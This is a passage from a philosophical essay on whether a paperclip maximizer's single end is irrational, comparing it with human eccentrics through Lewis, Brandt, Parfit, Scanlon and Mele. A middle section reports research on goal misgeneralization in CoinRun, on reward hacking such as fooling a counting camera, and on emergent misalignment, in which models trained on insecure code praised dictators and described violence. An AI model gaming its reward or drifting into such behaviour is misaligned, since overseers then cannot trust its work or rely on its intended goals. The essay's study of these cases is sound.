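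These two principles can conflict in the case of the paperclip maximizer. Suppose it melts down an ambulance for the steel. A charitable interpreter might say it wants to help people and wrongly believes the ambulance is dangerous. She would then expect it to stop once someone showed it that the ambulance was safe. But it agrees that the ambulance is safe, and melts down the next one. If she blocks its supply of steel, it switches to nickel, and if she shuts its factory, it builds another. To explain all this, she has to accept that it wants paperclips. The machine's skill at finding new means is good evidence about its end, because its changing plans all lead to paperclips.

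Skill alone is not enough, however. Suppose the machine builds a paperclip factory instead of a staple factory. It may value a paperclip twice as much as a staple and think each factory has a 50% chance of working. Or it may value them equally but think the paperclip factory has an 80% chance of working and the staple factory 40%. If both factories would produce the same number of items, the paperclip factory has twice the expected value in either case. The interpreter could tell the cases apart by showing the machine that both factories work and letting it choose again.

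Lewis later argued that behaviour can never rule out every perverse combination of beliefs and desires. The machine might ultimately want children to be happy and believe that each paperclip makes a child happy somewhere nobody can ever observe. It would then behave exactly like a paperclip maximizer. To exclude this interpretation, we have to say the machine is unlikely to hold such a groundless belief. In this case, charity about the machine's beliefs leads us to ascribe to it the stranger desire for paperclips.

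Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, made a change that could matter more for the comparison with humans. His example is a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. When it is in a certain physical state, it has a particular number in register 17, because of what that state does in calculators of this model. Lewis says that a defective 58C in the same state still has that number in the register, even though the state has different effects in it. In the same way, Karl may want fame because he is in a state that is a desire for fame in people generally, even if nothing about Karl alone would lead us to say so.

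So a grass-counter may be in the state that in other people is a wish for company, although it has never moved him to seek any. A machine that is the only one of its kind has no others to be compared with. Its copies would form a kind, but they would all want paperclips. Lewis claims only that almost every human being has a system of beliefs and desires that fits his principles, which leaves open whether a given machine has one. The man and the machine therefore differ in how we settle what they want. But if we do settle that each has his or its strange end, Lewis's principles don't imply that only the machine is irrational to have it.

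### What would full information change?

Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), called a desire rational if it would survive what he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly pictures the relevant facts, as vividly as possible and at appropriate times, without anyone telling him what he ought to want. Brandt expected this process to weaken or remove some desires because of how people learn. A man who has feared all dogs since one bit him might become less afraid by thinking about the many dogs that have never bitten anyone. A paperclip maximizer that doesn't learn in this way could repeatedly picture a starving child without coming to want to feed her.

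Peter Railton, in "Moral Realism" (1986), asked what a fully informed version of a person would want his actual self to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and longs for a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want him to want clear fluids instead. This is true partly because of Lonnie's own constitution. A paperclip maximizer has a different constitution, and a fully informed version of it would want its actual self to want whatever led to the most paperclips.

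In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith thought that a fully rational agent would be informed and would also try to make its desires more unified. A woman who wants to help her neighbour, her cousin and a colleague might come to want to help people in general, because this would make sense of the desires she already has. A paperclip maximizer's desires are already unified, since its desire for paperclips explains all the others. Smith also held that people have reasons of the kind we usually talk about only if all fully rational agents would converge in what they want. He was somewhat hopeful that they would, because moral argument has often led people to agree.

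The same information could affect the two agents differently. Suppose a grass-counter has never had a friend. Unlike Rawls's man, whose nature is to enjoy only counting, he has a dormant desire for friendship, and once he knew what it was like, he would want a friend's company for its own sake. He can spend Saturday counting grass, which has a value of 10 for him, or visit a neighbour. He thinks the visit has a 50% chance of going well, and he gives a good visit a value of 4. The expected value of visiting is 0.5 × 4 = 2, so he counts grass. Then he learns, vividly and in detail, what friendship is like. He still thinks the chance of a good visit is 50%, but he now gives one a value of 30. The expected value of visiting rises to 15, so he goes.

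The paperclip maximizer can run its machines on Saturday and make a million paperclips, or it can spend the day befriending the owner of a steel mill. At first it thinks there is only a 10% chance that she would then sell it enough cheap steel for four million paperclips. Then it learns everything the grass-counter learned about friendship, including how much friends will do for each other, and raises its estimate to 40%.

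| Agent | Value of staying at work | Expected value of the visit before | Expected value of the visit after | What the information changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass-counter | 10 | 0.5 × 4 = 2 | 0.5 × 30 = 15 | How much he values friendship |
| Paperclip maximizer | 1,000,000 clips | 0.1 × 4,000,000 = 400,000 clips | 0.4 × 4,000,000 = 1,600,000 clips | How likely it thinks it is to get the steel |

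The man now spends Saturday with his neighbour, and the machine spends it with the owner of a steel mill. If the mill closes, the machine will stop visiting the owner unless she can help it in some other way. The man may keep visiting his neighbour even after she falls ill and is no longer much fun.

In the example, the man comes to want his neighbour's company for its own sake. Someone might object that his final end hasn't changed either, because he wanted to enjoy himself all along and has just found out that friends are more enjoyable than grass. That could be true of some people, but then counting grass was never their final end, and they would stop visiting the neighbour if they found something more enjoyable to do.

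This man was never a coherent eccentric, because he gives up counting when he learns more. Rawls's man has no dormant desire for friendship, so he could learn everything about it and go on counting grass. In this respect he is like the machine. Most people's dormant desires may make coherent eccentrics very rare among humans, but they don't distinguish the machine from the few who exist.

Mark Johnston holds that someone who has never been moved by charm or sublimity doesn't know those values. If friendship is similar, a maximizer that is never moved by it can't be fully informed about it, however many novels it reads. We would then have to give up the claim that the machine can be as well informed as a man who has had friends. But Rawls's man isn't moved by friendship either, so he would lack the same knowledge. And a subjectivist need not agree that there is anything to know here beyond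 the facts about friendship and how it feels to people who are moved by it.

### Would agreement among humans include the machine?

If fully informed, coherent people would still disagree about whether strangers matter, then information and coherence don't lead every agent to care about strangers. People all feel hunger and pain, all depended on others as children, and nearly all feel some sympathy, which might bring them to agree. If they would disagree despite having this much in common, it would be surprising if a paperclip maximizer came to care about strangers just by learning more.

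Agreement among people would tell us much less about the machine. Fully informed people might all want friends because reason requires it of every agent, or because humans evolved to live in groups. Suppose someone thinks it 20% likely that idealization would lead every possible agent to want friends, and 80% likely that it does so, if at all, only because of human psychology. Idealized humans are certain to agree on the first hypothesis, and she thinks there is a 75% chance that they will on the second. If she finds that they agree, her confidence in the first hypothesis should rise from 20% to 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75), or 25%, and if they don't, it should fall to zero.

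Smith's hope that moral argument leads to agreement faces this problem when we apply it to machines, because everyone who has come to agree was human. The evidence would be stronger if argument alone persuaded people who felt no sympathy to care about strangers for their own sake, or if we met an intelligent species that had evolved to live alone and found that its members also cared about strangers for their own sake.

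### Which idealized self?

So far we have assumed that there is one answer to what an agent would want after idealization. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that for a human there may be many. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. A man who thinks of himself as an altruist learns that it would make him an egoist too. He ends up an egoist if idealization includes reading the novel, but he may remain an altruist if it doesn't. He might call the novel's effect brainwashing before reading it, but afterwards he would say that it had helped him see the truth.

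Carlsmith thinks the order in which a person learns things might also matter. Asking which procedure the idealized person would approve of does not help either, since people can easily come to approve of whatever procedure made them who they are. Carlsmith remarks that a person brainwashed into maximizing paperclips might well describe the experience as seeing the light.

This is a problem for the grass-counter with the dormant desire. He may lose interest in grass if he makes a friend first, but find friends a distraction if he first spends ten years learning to concentrate alone. There may be no fact about which of these is the right way to inform him, and so no fact about whether he is a coherent eccentric. Carlsmith doesn't think this makes everything indeterminate, though. A person's possible idealized selves might disagree about a lot and still nearly all agree that there is no point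 in eating as many bricks as possible.

A subjectivist may find it easier to say what a paperclip maximizer would want on reflection than what a human with unsettled values would want. Carlsmith describes a maximizer whose programmers have written its goal in a particular slot, so that we can give it more knowledge and intelligence without changing the goal. If it revises its beliefs by the ordinary rules of probability, the order in which it gets its evidence won't affect its final beliefs. It also judges changes to itself by its goal, so if reading a certain novel would make it produce fewer paperclips, it has a reason not to read it. A human whose values are still unsettled has no fixed goal by which to judge such changes.

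Even an agent with a single final end can have more than one idealized self if that end is vague. We assumed earlier that there is some answer to what counts as a paperclip. Without that assumption, a machine that began by studying wire might define paperclips by their shape, while a copy that began by studying offices might define them by their use. If paper ran out, only the first would keep making them.

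The goal of having as many paperclips as possible also doesn't settle how much risk to take. One machine might prefer a 1% chance of 200 million paperclips to a certain million, because the gamble's expected number is two million. A more cautious machine could take the certain million. To get a single answer, we would have to specify the machine's attitude to risk as well as its goal.

Not every machine stores its goal in a separate component. If a machine learned its goal from experience, along with everything else it knows, further experience might change the goal too, and the order of its experiences might matter as much as it does for people.

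## Does it matter that training set the end?

An AI system usually acquires its aims in training, along with its skills, and engineers seldom write them in by hand. Someone might therefore accept that Rawls's grass-counter makes no mistake of reason, but object that the paperclip maximizer has its end only because training put it there. The strength of this objection depends partly on how training works, and training gives a system its ends less directly than the objection assumes.

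### What reward does to a machine

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, and a training algorithm adjusts the program so that actions followed by reward become more likely. The reward is a number, and the engineers decide what earns it. Suppose a machine can press a left lever, which makes a paperclip, or a right lever, which does nothing. It presses the left lever with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where θ is a stored number. At first θ is 0, so p is 50%.

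Each paperclip earns a reward R of 10. After each paperclip, a simple training algorithm adds α × R × (1 − p) to θ, where α sets how fast the machine learns. If α is 0.1, the first paperclip raises θ to 0.5 and p to 62%. The second raises p to 71%, and after a hundred paperclips the machine presses the left lever about 99% of the time.

The machine may have no way of detecting R, which appears only in the algorithm's sum. When the engineers switch the algorithm off, the reward stops, but the machine keeps pressing the lever. Reward explains why the machine presses the lever, much as a breeder's choices explain why a sheepdog herds sheep, though the dog doesn't have to want what the breeder wanted.

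Large systems have billions of such stored numbers, but the reward depends only on what the system does. So it can't favour one end over another if both lead to the same behaviour during training. Suppose a camera counts the paperclips and the engineers reward a higher count. A machine that wants paperclips and a machine that wants a high count will earn the same reward, unless the second learns to raise the count without making paperclips, for example by holding a photograph of them up to the camera.

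### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports a case of this kind in CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which was the only source of reward. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers then put it in random places, the trained agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

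To test whether the agent was heading for the wall, the researchers made the wall permeable. In all 114 trials in which the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right. They also found that agents went for the coin much more reliably when it was somewhere else in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the main result, and found that an agent learned to look for the coin anywhere if its position varied within the rightmost fifth of each training level. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a method that produced the intended behaviour without any new information about reward.

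In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Chests were plentiful in training and keys were scarce. When the researchers reversed this, the agent could use only half the keys, but it went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chests. It seems to have come to treat keys as an end rather than a means, as a miser does with money he first wanted for what it would buy.

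The researchers treat a program as having a goal if its behaviour fits the pursuit of some reward better than it fits a fixed routine. In a small grid world, they calculated the probability that various programs were goal-directed. The result was 0.9999 for a program that reliably went to its target's former location, and 0.0674 for one that got stuck when it started from a new place. This test is undemanding. Quinn's radioman, who turns on radios without seeing any good in it, would probably pass it too, so passing doesn't show that the CoinRun agent values going right.

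A machine trained with rewards for making paperclips may not have paperclips as its end. The paperclip maximizer in the thought experiment has that end only by stipulation.

### Can engineers give any skill any end?

Dung argues in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that reinforcement learning supports something close to the orthogonality thesis. Engineers can train a system to become excellent at earning more or less any reward, provided the reward doesn't come too rarely. Even a large and sophisticated model can learn to maximize the score in a video game. Systems have also scored highly by doing things the designers didn't intend, such as moving in circles indefinitely. Dung concludes that the reward function and the system's skill at maximizing it are independent.

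He holds that the reward function determines a system's final goal, where "goal" is defined only by patterns of behaviour. CoinRun is a difficulty for this step, because the agent was rewarded for getting coins but learned to run right. This doesn't undermine his larger point, since the CoinRun agent also combined real skill with a pointless aim, even though nobody chose that aim.

Dung himself doubts how far the argument extends. He leaves open whether a wide variety of rewards could produce a superintelligence able to solve a wide range of complex problems in the real world. If engineers rewarded an untrained machine only for paperclips, it might never make the first one, and the algorithm would have nothing to reinforce. They might first have to reward it for exploring or for cooperating with people, and it could end up wanting to do those things for their own sake. Dung adds that his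 reasoning may not apply to systems that learn in other ways.

### What do language models prefer?

The most capable general systems, large language models, start with a different kind of training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, most of it written by people. Its developers then train it further, often with reinforcement learning, to act as an assistant.

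In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether such models have coherent preferences. They made 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), chosen to fit the model's answers. The probability of choosing x over y is Φ((μ(x) − μ(y))/√(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)), where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If μ(x) is 1, μ(y) is 0 and both spreads are 0.5, the model should choose x about 92% of the time.

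The fit was better for larger models. They also had fewer cyclic preferences, such as preferring x to y, y to z, and z to x. Choosing at random would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models had one in fewer than 1%. More capable models also had more similar utilities, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models learned from much the same text.

Some of the preferences were strange, such as GPT-4o implicitly valuing one Japanese life about as much as ten American ones. Others were familiar. GPT-4o discounted future money along the same kind of curve researchers have found in people. A machine that cared only about the total number of paperclips would not discount later paperclips at all.

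In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) think this evidence overstates how coherent the models are. Someone who prefers a good park to a museum should also prefer an excellent park to that museum. They built 100 ladders of seven statements, each rung a little more desirable than the last, and had models compare every rung with 30 other statements. On average, only 59.5% of the comparisons between a full ladder and another statement had no reversals, ranging from 10.1% to 80.1% across 16 model configurations. Yet when models compared two rungs of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one about 97% of the time.

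The test is strict, since one small dip counts as a failure, and most of the results did rise overall. Models did worst on religion and personal freedom, about which human authors disagree, and best on the survival of life and species. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models may be reproducing contradictions in their training text. They also found that larger models were not reliably more coherent, although letting a model reason before answering often helped.

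Coherent choices may not show that a model cares about anything. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first ranked outcomes by what each of seven models chose. They then had the models write competition entries, telling each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. Other models judged the entries without knowing what was at stake. Entries for an outcome the model had ranked highly beat entries for one it had ranked low 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Adding a direct appeal to try hard produced the better entry 76.8% of the time.

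A paperclip maximizer would do much better on the first of these tests. If the sponsor promised ten tonnes of paperclips, the maximizer would write the best essay it could. The grass-counter would presumably make the same effort for a season's access to a well-kept lawn.

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models start on the tasks they chose. The models chose the shorter version of a task more often when it was tedious, such as alphabetizing words, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors. They avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. Given free time to write, they produced 400 essays, 336 of them contemplative, and memory was the most common theme.

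Many of these preferences are hard to explain by what developers reward, since customers want models to do tedious work. The preferences also sound rather human, though Wang and colleagues didn't give people the same choices, so nobody knows how close the match is. Unlike Ajayi and colleagues, they found that more capable models were more coherent. But they measured coherence by counting preference cycles, and for choices among work tasks the trend largely disappeared when they excluded models that tended to favor either the first or the second option listed.

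### When narrow training spreads

Training a language model on one narrow task can change its behavior broadly. In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported training GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), the model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked about unrelated things. It did so in 20% of its answers to eight selected questions and in 6% of its answers to 48 questions that the researchers fixed in advance. The effect, which researchers call emergent misalignment, largely disappeared if the training presented the same code as material for a security course.

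Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, had models complete the sentence "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". After training on secure code, one model wrote "end the friendship." After training on insecure code, the same model described tracking the person down with a gun. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced this effect in GPT-4o, but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both very large. The effect tended to appear late in training. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping earlier avoided it and kept at least 90% of the coding skill.

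Other researchers question how robust the effect is. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) also reproduced it in *An Emergent Mirage*, but they found that good advice seemed to cure a model almost at once largely because the good answers were longer than the bad ones. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that two models with the same rate of bad answers may misbehave in entirely different ways.

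Several studies suggest why the effect spreads. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that steers the model towards such behaviour. The pre-training texts that activate it most strongly are quotations from morally questionable characters. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) searched a million web documents for the sources of similar patterns in open models and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

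Nadaf extracted the internal directions that separate a reckless speaker from a cautious one in one mid-sized model that had not yet been trained on bad advice. Blocking these directions during that training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to the model without the training produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. The block also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so its effect was not limited to the broader misalignment.

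None of these models became an agent whose only final end was insecure code. They seem to have moved towards a kind of character that people have written about many times. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah 2026) proposes a general account of AI assistants, in which pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters and later training selects and refines one of them. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, says in introducing this account that it wouldn't know how to train an assistant that was not human-like. If engineers rewarded a language model for paperclips, they might get something like an obsessive factory manager. They might even get a paperclip maximizer, since people have written about those too, but it would be playing a part from a human story.

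Resemblance to people can be superficial, though. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) reports that when models were told which values to hold, their answers to a questionnaire were related to one another much as people's are. But Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, warns that a model can closely match the average human answer to each question without its answers being related to one another as people's are.

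Even so, a language model is a poor stand-in for the paperclip maximizer. It has many preferences, mostly about human affairs, and they are often least consistent where people disagree. The CoinRun agent is closer in one way, because it has a single simple aim that did not come from human writing. But it can't think about its aim or see anything in favour of it. The maximizer is supposed to have an aim as simple as the CoinRun agent's and be at least as capable of reflection as a person, and none of these experiments involved such a system.

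### Can an origin discredit an end?

Learning where a belief came from can give you reason to drop it. If you believe your neighbour is a spy and then find out that a hypnotist planted the idea, you no longer have any reason to believe it, because he would have planted it whether or not it was true. Ends don't obviously work like this. If Hume is right that a passion doesn't represent anything, a planted desire to count blades of grass can't be false, so its origin can't give us reason to think it is.

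Because objectivists think some ends are worth having and others aren't, they could object that training gave the machine its end without regard to what is worth wanting. That would be a reason to suspect the end. But if making paperclips turned out to be worthwhile, the machine's history would hardly count against that end.

Brandt paid more attention to the origins of desires. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right*, he called a desire or aversion artificial if nobody could have acquired it from experience of the thing itself. For example, a boy might dread becoming a plumber because his parents grimaced whenever they mentioned plumbers. Brandt expected such an aversion to fade in cognitive psychotherapy, as the boy repeatedly pictured the work without the disapproval.

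The paperclip maximizer's end looks artificial in the same way. Reward trained the machine as his parents' faces trained the boy, and the engineers could just as easily have rewarded it for staples. If the machine kept learning while it pictured paperclips and received no reward, its interest might fade too. But if the engineers fixed its settings after training, its end would survive any amount of picturing, simply because the machine could no longer learn.

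It seems odd to call an end rational for that reason. But Brandt accepted that people, too, may learn some desires so early and so firmly that they never fade, and his definition counts those desires as rational. An artificial cause therefore makes a desire more likely to fail his test, but doesn't by itself make it irrational. The ends of the coherent eccentric and the paperclip maximizer would both pass, because we have stipulated that reflection doesn't change them.

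### Ann and Beth

The philosopher Alfred Mele described two agents in *Autonomous Agents* (1995) to show that a person's history can matter even when it makes no difference to what she is like now. Ann is an exceptionally hard-working philosopher who has come, through her own reflection, to value her work above almost everything else. Beth is just as talented but cares more about other things. Their dean wants more publications, so he has Beth brainwashed without her knowledge, and she wakes up with values just like Ann's. When she thinks about how she lives, she approves of it as fully as Ann does.

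Mele holds that Ann is autonomous in devoting herself to philosophy and that Beth is not, because the brainwashing bypassed Beth's capacities for controlling her mental life. Harry Frankfurt disagreed with this sort of verdict. He thought that if a person identifies with the desires that move her, it doesn't matter how she came to have them, even when judging whether she is responsible for what she does.

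Whoever is right about that, it is hard to find anything that Beth does less rationally than Ann. They have the same values and draw the same conclusions from the same evidence. If they have to choose between going to a party and finishing a paper, both will stay at home for the same reasons. Anyone who calls Beth's choice irrational and Ann's rational has to say that doing what she most valued was a mistake for Beth but not for Ann.

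The paperclip maximizer may be better off than Beth in one respect. The dean removed values that Beth already had, but a machine that starts training with random settings has none to remove. A language model is a less clear case. If it already had something like values when its developers trained it on insecure code, the change from ending a friendship to fetching a gun resembles what happened to Beth.

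In *Free Will and Luck* (2006), Mele imagined a goddess, Diana, who assembles a fertilized egg atom by atom because she has worked out that it will grow into a man who performs a certain action thirty years later. The man, Ernie, grows up in the ordinary way and thinks for himself. Nobody brainwashes him. Many people still doubt that he acts freely. But if he adds up a bill correctly on the day of the action, Diana's plan doesn't make his arithmetic any worse, and it is just as hard to see how it could worsen his reasoning about what to do.

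### Evolution and upbringing

People didn't choose their first ends either. Babies enjoy sugar and fear loud noises without having decided to. Langosco and colleagues compare their agents to humans, who evolved under selection for leaving descendants but tend to care more about things like food and love. Caring about these things may even have helped our ancestors leave descendants, since a creature with limited knowledge can do better by wanting rich food than by trying to calculate how each meal will affect how many descendants it has.

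If an end were irrational whenever its owner hadn't consented to the process that produced it, hunger and love for one's children would be irrational too. And no one could avoid having such ends by choosing all of her ends, because she would already need some end to prefer one choice to another.

The comparison is not exact. The post on *the persona selection model* notes that training a language model is quite unlike biological evolution or human learning. Evolution changes genes over many generations and leaves each child to learn for itself, while training adjusts the same system that will later act. Engineers also have purposes, which evolution lacks, but so do parents. A farmer may bring up his daughter to love farming because he wants someone to take over the farm, and we don't think she is irrational to love it.

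Dung suggests that in many AI systems, a process separate from the system's reasoning seems to fix its final goals, and that this may not be true of humans. A woman who grew up eating meat might come to care about pigs for their own sake, partly by reasoning about how farmers treat them. If ends are rational only when reasoning helped to produce them, the paperclip maximizer's end isn't rational, but neither is that of Rawls's grass-counter, who didn't reason his way to counting grass.

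### Is a bad origin a fault of reason?

Some philosophers think a person's rationality depends partly on where their desires came from. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster discussed the fox in the fable who can't reach some grapes and decides that he doesn't want them. Elster distinguished a thin theory of rationality, which requires only consistency, from a broad theory, which also requires that a person's desires be autonomous. The fox may be consistent, but he isn't rational on the broad theory, because a process he isn't aware of has fitted his desires to what he can get.

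Someone who holds the broad theory could call the paperclip maximizer irrational because training shaped its end without its knowledge. She would have to say the same of Beth, and of a grass-counter whose passion came from a blow on the head. If his love of counting grew out of a happy childhood in a park, she would need to explain why that process was acceptable and training was not. Elster gave no positive account of autonomous desires. He treated them as whatever is left after we set aside the desires produced by a short list of faulty processes.

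It also matters whether the agent knows about the process that gave it its end. The fox might want the grapes again if he understood why he had stopped wanting them. A coherent eccentric is fully informed, so he knows about the blow on the head and still wants to count grass. A fully informed paperclip maximizer would know which engineers rewarded it and that they nearly chose staples, and it would still make paperclips. A person in its place might resent the engineers, but only because people usually want other things too, such as not to be anyone's tool.

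The origin of an agent's ends is easier to connect with questions about autonomy and responsibility. If Beth neglects her oldest friend to finish a book, we may blame the dean more than her. If the paperclip maximizer melts down a hospital, we may blame whoever trained it, and perhaps nobody else. These judgments can be right even if neither agent reasoned badly. We blame the dean for changing what Beth cares about, and he did that whether or not she made a mistake in acting on it.

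An unusual origin can still make an agent less rational if it leaves the agent with an internal conflict. Beth's brainwashing might have been incomplete, so she still plans holidays she has no intention of taking. Hurried training might produce a machine that usually wants paperclips but sabotages its own factory whenever the lights are green. Both would be structurally irrational, as would someone with the same conflicts and an ordinary upbringing.

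## Must objectivists judge a machine as they judge a human eccentric?

Objectivists think that an end can be a mistake even if the agent who has it is consistent and well informed. They can say this of the coherent Caligula, or of the man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. Whether they must say the same of a paperclip maximizer depends on where they think reasons come from. Derek Parfit and T. M. Scanlon think reasons come from facts about the things an agent might want. Philippa Foot, in her later work, and Michael Thompson think they come from the kind of living thing the agent is. Christine Korsgaard and Michael Smith think they come from what it takes to be an agent at all.

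### Reasons that come from facts

In *Rationality and Reasons*, Parfit (2001) calls a reason to want something object-given if it comes from facts about that thing, and state-given if it comes from facts about having the desire. Suppose you know that someone will torture you tomorrow. You might be happier today if you wanted to be tortured, so you might have a reason to take a pill that gave you this desire. Parfit thinks the desire itself would still be irrational, because nothing about torture makes it worth wanting for its own sake.

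If engineers threatened to scrap a machine unless it wanted paperclips, the machine might likewise have a reason to keep wanting them. But that reason would not make paperclips worth wanting. To show that they are, we would have to find something good about paperclips apart from their usefulness, and it is hard to think of anything.

Some of the human eccentrics do worse by this test than others. Parfit accepts that the pleasure of doing what we want often gives us a reason to do it. Rawls's grass-counter enjoys counting, so he has a reason to count. He goes wrong only if he thinks the total matters apart from his enjoyment, or if he ignores good reasons to do something else. The man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays has a strong reason not to choose agony on a Tuesday, and the day is no reason to choose it. Caligula wants other people to suffer, but what suffering is like gives him a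 reason not to want that.

None of these verdicts depends on the agent's species. In *Normativity*, Parfit compares the claim that intense suffering is bad with the claim that 5 + 3 = 8. If the claim about suffering is true at all, it is true in every possible world, so suffering could not be just as it is without being bad. Building a machine that doesn't mind suffering wouldn't change this, just as building one that adds 5 and 3 and gets 9 wouldn't change the sum.

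Scanlon agrees that some truths about reasons are irreducible, meaning we can't explain them in other terms. In *Being Realistic About Reasons*, he argues that each domain, such as mathematics or practical reasoning, has its own standards for what is true in it. He also treats being a reason as a relation between a fact, an agent, the agent's circumstances and an action or attitude. A high pollen count may be a reason for a woman with hay fever to stay indoors, but not for her husband to join her.

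So an objectivist of this kind can judge the grass-counter and the machine differently if she can point to a difference like hay fever. The grass-counter's enjoyment is such a difference, unless the machine enjoys its work too.

### Missing a reason without being irrational

Parfit holds that reasons depend on the facts, while the rationality of a desire depends on what the agent believes. If you wrongly believe that your hotel is on fire, it may be rational to jump into the canal, although you have no reason to. In the same way, a machine that wrongly believed that each paperclip cured a sick child could rationally want to make paperclips. Parfit would call this desire rational even if the machine had no evidence for its belief, because the fault would then lie in the belief and not in the desire.

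A fully informed maximizer doesn't have this excuse. It might still believe that paperclips are worth making for their own sake. But for Parfit, a belief about what is worth wanting, unlike a belief about fires or cures, makes a desire rational only if the belief itself is rational. He would presumably say that the maximizer's belief is not.

But he calls a mistaken desire irrational only in extreme cases, much as we reserve the word "wicked". A desire is irrational if the agent's beliefs make it clearly and strongly contrary to reason. If the case against it is weaker, the agent is open to rational criticism but not irrational.

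Scanlon uses the word "irrational" more narrowly than Parfit. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he calls people irrational only when their attitudes conflict with their own judgments about what they have reason to do or feel. Suppose a woman is mildly relieved when her dentist postpones a painful operation for a year, although she thinks the delay makes it no better. Scanlon would call her relief irrational, and Parfit would call it a minor lapse. If a man prefers agony next Tuesday to mild pain on Wednesday and sees nothing wrong with this, Parfit calls him very irrational and Scanlon does not. Parfit thinks they disagree only about the word, since both consider the man's mistake more serious than the woman's.

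Someone who says that the grass-counter "is not irrational" may therefore be an objectivist who uses the word as Scanlon does. The same person can say that a maximizer is not irrational, provided it judges that paperclips are worth making, and still hold that it fails to recognize nearly every reason it has. Scanlon would call the maximizer irrational if it came to agree with Parfit that paperclips don't matter but kept making them. He would have to say the same of a grass-counter who stopped believing that counting grass was worthwhile but kept doing it.

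Something can fail to respond to reasons without being irrational. A thermostat that heats an empty house isn't reasoning badly. Scanlon thinks we can ask for reasons only for what he calls judgement-sensitive attitudes. Smith, in *Parfit's Mistaken Metaethics*, quotes his definition of these as attitudes that an ideally rational person would form on judging that there were sufficient reasons for them, and lose on judging that there were not. Hope and admiration are examples, but dizziness isn't. Parfit similarly counts thirst and hunger as non-rational.

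A machine's drive to make paperclips might be more like thirst than like admiration, in which case we can't call the drive irrational. But we may still be able to assess the machine's decision to act on it. If a man adrift on a raft drinks a child's share of the water, his thirst isn't irrational, but we can ask whether he had good enough reason to drink. We can ask the same of a maximizer that decides to melt down a hospital, if it can judge what counts for and against doing so.

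A maximizer might be able to make judgments about reasons and still never see that pain matters. Scanlon thinks that a person who understands that an act will injure others, but judges that this is no reason against it, is open to criticism because he has considered the matter and reached the wrong answer. This seems true even if he could never have reached the right one. A man who can't be taught that 7 × 8 is 56 is still wrong when he says 54. So on Scanlon's view, a maximizer is merely non-rational if it can't make judgments about reasons, but if it makes them and gets them badly wrong, it is mistaken in the way Caligula is.

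### What if it feels no pain?

Parfit's most persuasive examples are about an agent's own suffering. Besides the man who ignores future Tuesdays, he describes someone who chooses an hour of agony tomorrow over an hour of mild pain now, and a smoker who doesn't care what happens to her later in life. Many people who doubt that reason requires anything of Caligula will agree that these three are making a mistake.

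A paperclip maximizer that feels nothing can't make the mistake of overlooking its own future agony, because it will have none. Suppose it needs repairs that will reduce its output by 40,000 paperclips if the engineers do them on Tuesday and by 10,000 if they wait until Wednesday. It chooses Wednesday, planning for its future output as carefully as anyone could.

An objectivist can still object that the machine's end is trivial. By Parfit's standards this seems a fairly weak complaint, since nothing about a harmless paperclip is a reason either to want it or not to want it. When a man spends his life on something trivial, we usually also think of what he is missing, such as friends or music, but a machine that can't benefit from anything isn't missing out. Parfit mentions that some objectivists think knowledge is worth achieving in itself. If they are right, the machine may be ignoring a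 reason to learn the history of Portugal, but few people would call it irrational for that.

The machine's indifference to others is more serious. Suppose it could spare a stranger an hour of agony by making one fewer paperclip, but it makes the paperclip anyway. The man who chooses a painful Tuesday has a strong reason against his choice and no reason for it. The machine's choice looks much the same, except that the agony is someone else's.

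According to Parfit, most objectivists don't think reason requires us to be impartial. They allow us to care more about ourselves and the people we love. This may excuse a man who lets a stranger suffer to protect himself or his daughter, but the maximizer isn't protecting anyone. Even Hume's man, who would rather see the world destroyed than have his finger scratched, is protecting himself. So if an objectivist thinks that a stranger's agony gives every agent some reason to prevent it, she has no opposing reason to weigh in the machine's case, and may find it easier to call the machine irrational than to call a selfish human irrational.

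On Foot's 1972 view, only an agent's own interests give it reasons regardless of what it wants. The man who ignores future Tuesdays falls short of this standard by neglecting his interests. The same standard applies to the machine, which cannot violate it because it has no interests to neglect.

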